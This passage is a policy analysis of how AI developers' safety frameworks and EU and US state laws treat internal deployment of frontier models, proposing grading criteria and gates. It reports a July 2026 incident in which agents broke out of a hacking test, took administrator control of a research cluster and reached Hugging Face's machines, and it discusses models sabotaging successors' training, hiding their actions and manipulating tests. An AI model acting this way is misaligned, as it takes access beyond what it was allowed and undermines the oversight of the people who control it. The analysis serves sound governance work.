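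Two other OpenAI documents deal with related subjects. The safety-case guidelines of September 2026 cover reinforcement learning, and according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI expressly left out internal and external deployment. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its safety measures for a European code of practice. It says there that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practice goes beyond the law. The November post is therefore the fullest account for now of what happens when a model moves into staff use, though it describes OpenAI's current practice, which is easier to change than a formal commitment.

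### Anthropic's usage threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, comes closest to making internal use itself the trigger. The policy's main table has a column for "Capability or usage threshold", and one row covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system crosses this threshold if four things are true of it:

- People rely on it heavily.
- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
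- It has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own.
- It has at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge, meaning that it could hide what it is doing.

Together, these must make it plausible that the system could, deliberately or inadvertently, commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, because those systems have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

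The first two conditions concern use, so a company can push a model over the threshold without changing the model. Three researchers with a copy in a sandbox rely on it for little, and it has no sensitive access. If the company gives the same model to all its engineers and lets it change training code, all four conditions may hold within a month. The company could in principle go back below the threshold by withdrawing access, but it would still have to check the code the model had written in the meantime.

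Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest on what the models can't do. Later it would probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to keep meeting the industry-wide recommendation but does not guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

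The conditions fit a case in which a developer trusts a model that turns out to be untrustworthy, but they fit the July incident at OpenAI less well. OpenAI did not rely on the agents involved for its work and had not meant to give them access to anything sensitive, yet they gained administrator control of a research cluster. The definition does not specify whether "extensive access" includes access that a model could gain without being given it.

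#### Which internal models enter a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model. Under section 3.1 of the policy, it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that those risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

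Anthropic compares each internal model with those covered in earlier reports, so it doesn't have to analyse near-identical models again and again. This also means that a series of small internal upgrades should eventually add up to a significant difference. But the test compares models, while much of the risk comes from how they are used. A model no more dangerous than its predecessor could move from 100 engineers to the entire company without meeting the description.

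The minimum is less demanding than it looks, because "fully autonomous" is a strict condition. If the policy uses the phrase as the R&D Automation Index does, this clause would not have required Anthropic to include a model in a report even when tens of thousands of agents were working at the company in August 2026. Anthropic can still include models for other reasons, and its August report covered the unreleased Model 2.

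The deadline for publishing an analysis also differs between public and internal models. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has analysed, it promises to publish an analysis with the release. For an internal model, it has 30 days from the day it determines that the model meets the risk test. If staff start using a model widely on 1 March and the company concludes on 10 April that the model's risks are significantly higher, the analysis is due on 10 May, 70 days after wide use began. If the company takes longer to reach its conclusion, the analysis is due later.

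The policy partly makes up for this by requiring Anthropic to explain, in a later Risk Report, any decision to deploy such a model internally between reports, and to say whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This review should help managers avoid repeating a mistake, but it comes after the model has been deployed.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which can inform many people about a model that few can use.

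One older text grades employees' access more finely, though it concerns a model's weights. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to give staff only temporary access to the weights, with the fewest permissions they needed, on a page that also records changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Each request would require a justification and an employee's approval. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, but they show that a company can design access around a purpose and an end date when it considers something valuable enough that others might steal it.

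### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whether an internal deployment needs a safety review depends partly on its size. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind already prepared a safety case, an argument that it had reduced the risks to a manageable level, before releasing a model that had reached certain levels. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models at its levels for machine learning research and development, which concern AI that greatly speeds up or automates AI research.

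Here the review applies only when a model has both the ability and the scale. This avoids burdening small tests while still covering research models, which can be dangerous without leaving the company. But the framework gives no number for "large-scale". The term could refer to half the company's engineers, or to one team whose agents use half of its research computing, so an engineer reading the rule would have to ask someone whether it applied.

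Meta's earlier rule, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it gave fewer people access to a model as the danger rose. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development and limit access to "a small number of experts".

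Meta's rule capped use rather than setting out a series of stages. It was unusually clear that a more dangerous model should have fewer users, and a model in the worst category could never become the company's everyday tool. The rule did not specify how many people could use such a model or for how long. It covered help for human attackers, so an agent that damaged Meta's own systems by mistake would not obviously have triggered it.

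The 2026 version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, uses a single term for all internal access, so an employee cannot tell from it when a pilot in one team has expanded enough to need reassessment.

### The criteria side by side

The table shows which of the four criteria from the earlier sections each developer uses to distinguish kinds of internal use. It marks a model's ability to act alone separately, because that differs from the autonomy a company allows the model.

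| Text | People | Reach | Autonomy | Duration | Any number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, three stages (2026) | Staff or outsiders | Yes: inside or outside isolation | No | No | None for the stages |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No | No | Only as an ability | No | None for access |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Through reliance, without a headcount | Yes: access to sensitive assets | Yes: fully autonomous research | No | 30 days to report; none for use |
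| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | "Large-scale", undefined | No | Only as an ability | No | None for scale |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Yes: a core team or a few experts | No | No | No | None |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) | Staff or outsiders | No | No | No | None |

The duration column is the most surprising, because none of the texts uses an end date to distinguish testing from ordinary use, although one would be easy to enforce. Developers do set time limits in practice, but the limit in Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview applied to testing, not use.

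### Judgement or fixed numbers

Anthropic has tried fixed numbers, and its experience is the best evidence for the developers' case against them. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and a safety margin wide enough to cover a model with six times the effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that the delay had improved their quality. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The sixfold margin failed because the company's methods could not predict so precisely what a larger model could do.

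Such numbers have not become easier to set since then. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The current policy therefore asks for strong arguments but doesn't specify which tests a developer should use to support them. Anthropic admits that this has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

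OpenAI's research on measuring alignment supports the same conclusion. Test environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and evidence that justified confidence in one model may not be enough for its successor. OpenAI adds that internal use is hard to compare between models because the users and tasks keep changing, and that rare failures can take a long time to appear. A rule that allowed wide access after 50 employees had used a model for three weeks without a serious incident might have suited a model that answered questions, but three weeks could be too short to reveal the most important failures of an agent that works alone for days.

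Stein-Perlman's objection that a commitment without a stated level of assurance doesn't tie a developer to anything in particular applies here too. His post appeared in April 2025, and the subtitle of the version on his own site calls OpenAI's framework "underspecified". The newer texts' terms, "large-scale", "extensive" and "significantly", are hardly more precise. By contrast, Anthropic could report that its tests were three days late because its policy contained a deadline. If the policy had called for "timely" tests, there would probably have been nothing to report.

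The people who apply the vague terms also have a stake in the answer. A manager who wants to give a strong new model to every team can argue in good faith that its risks don't "significantly exceed" those of the last one, and nobody can prove otherwise until there is an incident.

Part of the disagreement goes away if a number is used only to trigger a review. The developers have good reasons to doubt that anyone can choose in advance a number that certifies a model as safe, since that number has to be right. A number that triggers a review can be crude, because if it is too low, the company carries out a review it didn't need, and if it is too high, the company can still use its judgement and hold a review earlier.

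Developers already accept this kind of number in some of their rules. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for specific thresholds that would block progress if a model recognises tests too often. Anthropic's policy defines "competitive costs" for automated research as costs within a factor of five. Its clause on large-scale, fully autonomous research already has the right structure, since it sets a minimum and leaves everything above it to judgement. If Anthropic put a figure on "large-scale", such as a number of agents running at once, it might well have to revise the figure every few months. Between revisions, though, its staff and outside reviewers could get a yes or no answer on whether the company had passed it.

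## Where do laws draw the line between testing and use?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none of these laws grades internal access. The EU's AI Act is modeled on product safety law, so it is unclear whether a developer that only uses its own model has supplied a product. The three state laws cover internal use directly but don't define the key terms.

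### "Own use" in the AI Act

The AI Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service in the Union, wherever the company is based. *Placing on the market* means making a system available on the Union market for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its first use, either to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

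The words "own use" are the main reason to think the Act covers internal deployment. As Pistillo points out, the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between customers and employees. A developer that gives an in-house agent to its staff in Paris has therefore arguably put it into service.

Pistillo finds three other routes to the same result. The Act covers anyone based in the Union who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include a foreign developer's European staff. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the Union, such as research results that an agent in California produces for colleagues in Paris. Finally, a developer might place a system on the market by using it in its own business, since other EU texts define commercial activity that broadly. Pistillo doubts this reading because it stretches the ordinary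 meaning of "market" and leaves almost no difference between the Act's two triggers.

The definition of putting into service also comes closest to a legal line between testing and use, because it refers to first use for the intended purpose. Ten people trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a new coding agent are not using it for its intended purpose, but an engineer who has it fix a bug in a product is. The line has two weaknesses. The provider's own instructions and technical documents determine the intended purpose, so the developer has considerable control over when first use happens. Only the first use counts, so extending the agent from 20 engineers to 5,000 is not a new event.

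### Systems and models

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, but it applies to providers of general-purpose AI models only when they place a model on the market. A system adds an interface, tools and permissions to a model. On a quick reading, a general-purpose model that stays inside the company is therefore outside the Act, including the duty of general-purpose model providers to assess and reduce large-scale "systemic" risks.

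Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97 of the Act. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, and they help courts interpret its articles. Under this one, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Almost any useful internal deployment involves building the model into a system, because an agent needs tools and permissions. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the strongest ones.

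A developer could object that a recital can't override an article. Pistillo uses the same principle to reject a broad research exemption that another recital seems to offer. He would presumably reply that Recital 97 only clarifies what "placing on the market" means, but Kwon and Casper note that key boundaries of the Act's scope remain untested.

According to Pistillo, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market, which supports applying the law to internal use. Under Recital 97, however, the duties for models do not apply to a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights.

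The two texts are consistent if the Commission's example refers to internal processes on which a product depends. The duties would then cover a model that keeps a paid service running but not one that only tidies up meeting notes. An agent that writes training code for next year's product is harder to classify. The company could argue that its engineers would have managed without the agent, but that argument gets weaker as agents write more of the code, and at Anthropic they already write most of it. Pistillo quotes the exception but doesn't account for it in his conclusion, which makes the case for coverage look somewhat stronger than it is.

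### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that a company also sells, or uses for its own accounting, has more than one purpose. Under Recital 25, other systems remain subject to the Act even when used for research, and product-oriented research does not qualify for this exemption.

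The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. He derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour counts as scientific research on both tests. So does a model that researchers build to see how its internal computations work. Work on making better use of the company's processors counts as product research.

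There are good objections to both tests. Scientific research can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and the EU's data protection law describes it broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, accepts that the Commission might extend the exemption to research on that scale. Purpose is also hard to apply, since a new learning method may begin as pure research and end up in the next product.

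The word "or" creates another opening in the exemption, which covers "AI systems or AI models". A developer could build a system solely for scientific research around a general-purpose model that it also sells. Pistillo leaves open whether that system would be exempt, and another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends with the first internal deployment, because a company can put a system into service for its own use. A developer might argue instead that it covers everything up to public release. Recital 25 supports Pistillo's reading, because under it the Act applies once a company puts into service a system that results from such research. Kwon and Casper read the article the same way, but they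 cite Pistillo for much of their analysis of the Act, so their agreement is not independent support.

It is less clear which activities the exclusion covers. Anthropic's staff were already using Opus 4.6 during its late training. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would not cover that training but would cover the engineers' work with the same checkpoints, at least if some of the engineers were in Europe.

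### What European regulators would learn

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for models. Under Measure 7.1, signatories submit a Model Report that describes how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, so regulators could learn of an in-house version with weaker protections. Measure 7.3 adds a high-level account of how the developer plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

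Charnock and colleagues object that Measure 7.1 doesn't specify what information about internal use a developer has to give. A sentence such as "staff use the model for coding and research" might be enough.

It is also unclear when a Model Report is due. Kwon and Casper write that developers owe one only when they place a model on the market, so for models that stay inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety processes. This is in tension with their view that Recital 97 treats most internal models as placed on the market, since a Model Report should then be due for those models too. A developer that rejects this reading would not send one.

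The law is clearer for a model that a company later releases. Pistillo separates the dispute over internal deployment from the duty to assess systemic risks throughout a covered model's lifecycle, including development before release. A developer that sells a model therefore can't ignore what happened while the model was used internally. This duty is of little help if the model never reaches a customer.

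### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, *deploying* a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An outside red-teamer's access is therefore testing, and employee access is never deployment, however many employees have it.

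The statute covers internal use separately, through a safety framework that large developers must publish and follow. The framework must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also describe how developers review their assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The statute prescribes no particular assessment, so the state would mostly be holding a company to its own description. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

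Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they name. A developer that carried out no assessment in a given period would seem to have nothing to send, so the requirement is looser than the quarterly reporting Kwon and Casper describe. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. The same amendments lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

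SB 53 also has a narrow exception for testing. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. One such incident is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. A test of hacking ability isn't obviously such an evaluation, so a break-out during a hacking test, like OpenAI's in July 2026, could be reportable if it met the other conditions.

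The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law. The definition of "deploy" is the same, and so is the phrase about extensive internal use, but New York is stricter in several ways:

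- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles internal risks.
- A schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of the state office in charge.
- That office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law permits this for incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't mention the summaries.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

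The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state but has no general exemption for companies' research.

Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also covers internal use. A developer's framework must address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a bill-tracking service's summary of the enrolled text. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) reports that developers must also regularly send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency. In the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, catastrophic risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as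 well as deploying it, as in the other two states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### One model under every law

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue, a model above the 10^26 threshold, and 4,000 staff in California, New York, Chicago and Paris. People in every office take part at each stage. First, ten testers question an isolated copy of the model for two weeks. Then 200 researchers use it for experiments that should improve the next model. Next, it becomes the coding agent for the whole company, and finally the company releases it. The example assumes that all the laws are fully in force.

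| Stage | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ten testers | Probably outside, as testing before first use | Framework and incident reporting apply; "extensive" use is very unlikely |
| 200 researchers | Disputed | Framework and summaries apply; "extensive" is arguable |
| Company's coding agent | Probably inside, unless the exception for internal processes applies | "Extensive" on any ordinary reading |
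| Release | Inside | Deployment, so a public transparency report is due |

The state laws apply first, before the testers log in, because the frameworks they require must cover all of a large developer's frontier models. New York's law applies even earlier, since a large developer must file a disclosure statement about itself before it develops a frontier model in the state. It is unclear whether the ten testers' work counts as "internal use" for the periodic summaries, because neither law defines the term. Illinois appears to follow the same pattern, with duties concerning internal use and a transparency report before deployment.

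The 200 researchers are the hardest case. On Pistillo's reading, the AI Act applies because they are doing product-oriented research with a system the company has put into service. The company could answer that the researchers are still testing the model, which would exempt their work under Article 2(8). It could also claim the scientific exemption, but that claim is weak because the experiments are meant to improve a product. The claim would be much stronger if the researchers had built a small model purely to study how deception arises.

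In California and New York, the dispute would be over "extensively", which is as vague as Google DeepMind's "large-scale". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to duration, volume, integration with other systems or reliance on the output. A company that measures by headcount could delay its review until the coding agent is introduced, because the researchers are only 5% of the staff.

The state review should have taken place by the time the company uses the model as its coding agent, but the company doesn't have to tell the public about the model until release, when the transparency report is due. By then, the agent may have written much of the next model's training code.

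### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these regimes, which they trace to rules for products that companies finish first and sell afterwards.

In the example, the stage with 200 researchers shows the first of these, unclear scope. Kwon and Casper find a starker case in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But the ban it relies on for enforcement applies only to deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody, so a company could run a powerful system internally for years without triggering the ban.

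The second problem is that compliance is fixed at one moment. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different model, although the company could call each change immaterial. In the example, the company could expand access from 200 researchers to 4,000 staff in a week, and the state might read about it nearly three months later.

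The EU's Code handles this better in principle. Signatories may have to update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained access to more tools, which is close to the idea of reach. But they must do so only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the change has materially undermined their earlier case for safety, so the developer still makes the judgement.

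The third gap is that only the developer knows how capable a model is and how the company uses it. A regulator needs those facts to tell whether the law applies, but it often can't demand them until it has shown that the law applies. New York's disclosure statement helps by identifying the developers, their owners and their offices. It doesn't include their internal models, so the state would learn that the company in the example exists but not that it has a coding agent.

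Internal use can leave evidence outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face's machines in July, so Kwon and Casper go slightly too far in claiming that it generates no outside signals. Flawed training code leaves no such evidence, so insiders may be the only people who can report it. But SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill.

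Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to make a law's scope clearer. The law could list functions that trigger its duties, such as consequential work that the company relies on, access to sensitive infrastructure, or operation with reduced safeguards. This would cover the 200 researchers whatever the company called their work, but regulators would depend on the company's own description of that work. A mechanical threshold, such as a limit on the total compute a model may use before a review, would be easier to verify, but it might miss a small, dangerous deployment or cover a large, harmless one.

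New York could adopt either approach without a new statute, because the office in charge of the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it and could define "extensively" in those rules. In California, the Department of Technology recommends updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but extensive internal use is not among the terms it reviews.

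## How could the criteria be combined into grades?

A regulator defining "extensive" internal use, or a company writing rules for its own staff, would have to turn four criteria (people, reach, autonomy and duration) into a decision about which conditions apply. Regulators of drugs, pesticides and chemicals already do something similar, because companies in those fields also have to try out products before anyone knows how dangerous they are.

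### How other fields grade tests

In the United States, a new drug generally goes through three phases of trials in people. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, a continuously updated online copy of the federal rule, describes the purpose and rough size of each phase. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people and tests whether the drug works for a particular condition. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and assesses whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

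These sizes are approximate. A plain-language guide from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives 20 to 100 people for phase 1, and the phases may overlap. Trials grow partly because rare harms tend to appear only in large groups. If none of 80 people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3.7% (at 95% confidence). If none of 3,000 people has it, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%.

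The US Environmental Protection Agency grades pesticide tests mainly by area. According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, a company often needs a permit to test an unregistered pesticide in the field, but generally doesn't need one for a trial on up to 10 acres of land, or one acre of water, if the only purpose is to learn about the pesticide's properties. Even for these small trials, the company usually has to destroy any food crops involved or feed them only to experimental animals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), the tester must also expect no pest-control benefit from the trial.

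Stix and colleagues modelled their proposed limits on internal access partly on the rules for test-marketing new chemicals. As they describe, companies must tell the EPA the maximum quantity they will make, the maximum number of people they will supply, the maximum number who may be exposed, how long the trial will last and how it differs from full commercial production.

Distinguishing people supplied from people exposed would be useful for AI, since an agent used by only five engineers may write code that reaches every customer. The rule about crops would also be useful, because a company could allow a short trial of a coding agent with a light review if it discards the code afterwards, but treat the trial as ordinary use if it keeps the code.

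The numbers from drug trials don't carry over to AI models. Most of the risk in a drug trial falls on people who agreed to take the drug, whereas an agent can damage systems belonging to people who know nothing about the trial. A drug also stays the same through all three phases, while a model may change every week. One patient's side effects usually don't make the next patient's more likely, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had passed discoveries to one another, so the calculation for 80 patients would not hold for 80 agents working together.

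### A matrix for outside evaluators

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, offers a closer model. It uses a matrix to compare the kinds of access that developers might give to outside evaluators. Each row is a kind of access, such as sending queries to the model or changing its weights, and each column is a security risk, such as theft of the model. Each cell is rated high if the access is a primary means of attack, medium if it helps meaningfully, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited.

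Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk. It has high ratings for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it as a weapon and keeping access after authorisation ends. Query access is among the least risky kinds overall, but it also has a high rating for bypassing safeguards. If each row of the matrix were graded by its highest rating, seven of the eight would be high, and the grades would barely distinguish asking a model questions from changing its internals.

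They match each risk with its own controls instead of combining the ratings into a score. For example, they match access that continues too long with credentials that expire automatically, and stolen passwords with hardware security keys. A developer can look up the risks of a particular arrangement and choose controls for them.

This method transfers to internal access better than the ratings do. The ratings come from a Google-supported project that drew on published research, known incidents and consultations with experts. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative", and they apply only to outsiders. Configuration, which covers system prompts and safety instructions, is the only row without a high rating. But this access may be much more dangerous if a company's own agent has it, because an agent that can edit its settings may be able to give itself more permissions.

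### Scoring four deployments

The scales and deployments in this example are hypothetical, and no company uses them. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3:

| Score | People | Reach | Autonomy | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 20 | Nothing outside a chat window or sandbox | Answers questions only | Up to one month |
| 1 | 21 to 200 | Reads company code | A person checks each step | Up to three months |
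| 2 | 201 to 1,000 | Changes files on the research cluster | Hours between checks | Up to a year |
| 3 | More than 1,000 | Changes production systems or uses the open internet | Days between checks | Longer, or no end date |

Four deployments then score as follows, with three ways of combining the numbers:

| Deployment | People | Reach | Autonomy | Duration | Sum | Highest score | Reach × autonomy |
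|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sandbox test: 12 testers, sealed sandbox, unattended runs of several hours, two weeks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B. Cluster research: 40 researchers, write access to the cluster, close supervision, two months | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C. Staff chat: 3,000 staff, no tools, no end date | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| D. Agent fleet: five engineers, 1,000 agents changing production code, unattended for days, two weeks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

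**The sum** gives the staff chat and the agent fleet the same grade. The chat gets six points for having many users and no end date, and the fleet gets six for changing live software for days without a human check. Adding scores lets a low number on one criterion cancel a high number on another. If the fleet's trial had no end date, its sum would be 9. The company could bring it back to 6 by shortening the trial, but the agents would be just as dangerous on any given day.

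Weighting the criteria can separate the two deployments. If reach and autonomy count double, the totals become 4, 8, 6 and 12. But then one step of reach counts as much as two steps of headcount, and nobody has the incident data to justify that or any other ratio. A company that chose its own weights could also adjust them until its favourite project got an acceptable grade.

**Using the highest score** also gives the staff chat the same grade as the agent fleet, and the sandbox test the same grade as the cluster research. Its advantage is caution, because low scores can't offset a high one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses this method for agents that businesses build for themselves. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. It also calculates an average to help separate the lower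 tiers, but under its published thresholds the average can never change the result. An average of 1.5, the minimum for the middle tier, requires a score of at least 2 on some dimension, which is already enough for that tier.

A scale with many dimensions puts many agents in the top tier. In this framework, long-term memory scores 3, so an assistant that only remembers a user's meeting notes gets the same tier as an agent authorized to carry out financial transactions. The top tier then contains so many kinds of agent that it gives reviewers little help deciding which to examine first.

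**Reach times autonomy** clearly separates the fleet, which scores 9, from the cluster research, which scores 2. Multiplying makes sense for accidents and misbehaviour, because an agent that can change nothing does little damage however long it runs. But the method gives the sandbox test zero, which assumes that the sandbox holds. If the failure of its weakest barrier would give access to the open internet, a worst-single-failure rule gives the test a reach of 3 and a score of 6, three times that of the cluster research. The staff chat also scores zero, although any of 3,000 people could use it to plan something harmful.

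The results also depend on how the scales are numbered. If the scores ran from 1 to 4, the four products would be 3, 6, 1 and 16. The sandbox test and the staff chat would no longer tie, although nothing about either had changed. Scores like these rank situations but don't measure amounts, so multiplying them can produce meaningless differences.

A more elaborate formula doesn't remove the problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on risk in networks of agents, calculates:

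*Score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool risk*

Impact can score up to 10, autonomy up to 5 and tool risk up to 20, and the maximum combined score is 38. In the paper's example, a read-only agent with 60 tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 scores 9.2, which correctly puts it in the lowest tier. Simply adding the criteria, with no cap on tool risk, would give it 32 and place it near the top. But the lowest tier covers every score below 15.2, so it also includes an agent with maximum impact and tool risk and an autonomy of 1, which scores 14. That agent is safe only if its supervisor checks its actions carefully.

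Composite scores can also include assumptions that don't suit frontier developers. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring the risk of AI systems in use, suggests a context value of 0.50 to 0.70 for low-stakes or internal-use systems, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 for uses such as biometric identification. The lower range may be sensible for an office tool, but it would also apply to an agent that writes its successor's training code. *AURA* (2025) scores an agent's risk from 0 to 100 and converts the score into a level, but it also shows the percentage that each context and dimension contributes. That breakdown is probably more useful than the total because it shows what the company would have to change.

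### Separate gates

An alternative is to give each criterion its own gate, a condition that applies once a deployment meets a trigger, whatever its other scores. For the same four deployments, a simple set of gates might look like this:

| Trigger | Condition | Deployments covered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 users, or anyone with a helpful-only version | Log requests, look for misuse, and vet users of helpful-only versions | Staff chat |
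| The model can change anything outside a sandbox | A person approves changes that are hard to undo | Cluster research, agent fleet |
| The company relies on a barrier to contain the model's code | People or models attack the barrier regularly | Sandbox test, cluster research |
| More than an hour passes between human checks | Live monitoring, with a tested way to stop the run | Sandbox test, agent fleet |
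| Access lasts more than a month or has no end date | A new safety review and a named person who decides on renewal | Cluster research, staff chat |

The sandbox test now needs monitoring and a tested barrier, which suits its risks better than a score of zero. The staff chat needs a record of misuse and a review date, but not a week of attacks on network controls that the model can't reach.

Having only five users or lasting only two weeks does not make the agent fleet safer. If the engineers can't properly consider every change that needs approval, the company has to run fewer agents or remove the agents' permission to make such changes. A total score of 6 would not show that either step is needed.

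Grades should not be based on the number of gates, because the conditions are different kinds of requirements, and two demanding ones can matter more than three routine ones. For example, the cluster research meets three triggers and the agent fleet only two, but the fleet is more dangerous.

The main weakness of gates is that they can miss combinations. A company could give 200 people access for 30 days to an agent that runs for 59 minutes at a time and stay just below three triggers. A few combined gates would help where there is a clear reason for them. For example, an agent that can change production systems and runs for more than an hour without a check might need a second approval from outside the team using it.

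A rule that applies only when several criteria are all met should use few criteria, because each added condition excludes more cases. Google DeepMind already requires both a level of ability and a large scale before a safety review applies, and Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes use has four conditions that must all hold. In the example, a rule that required a score of at least 2 on all four criteria would not cover any of the deployments, not even the agent fleet.

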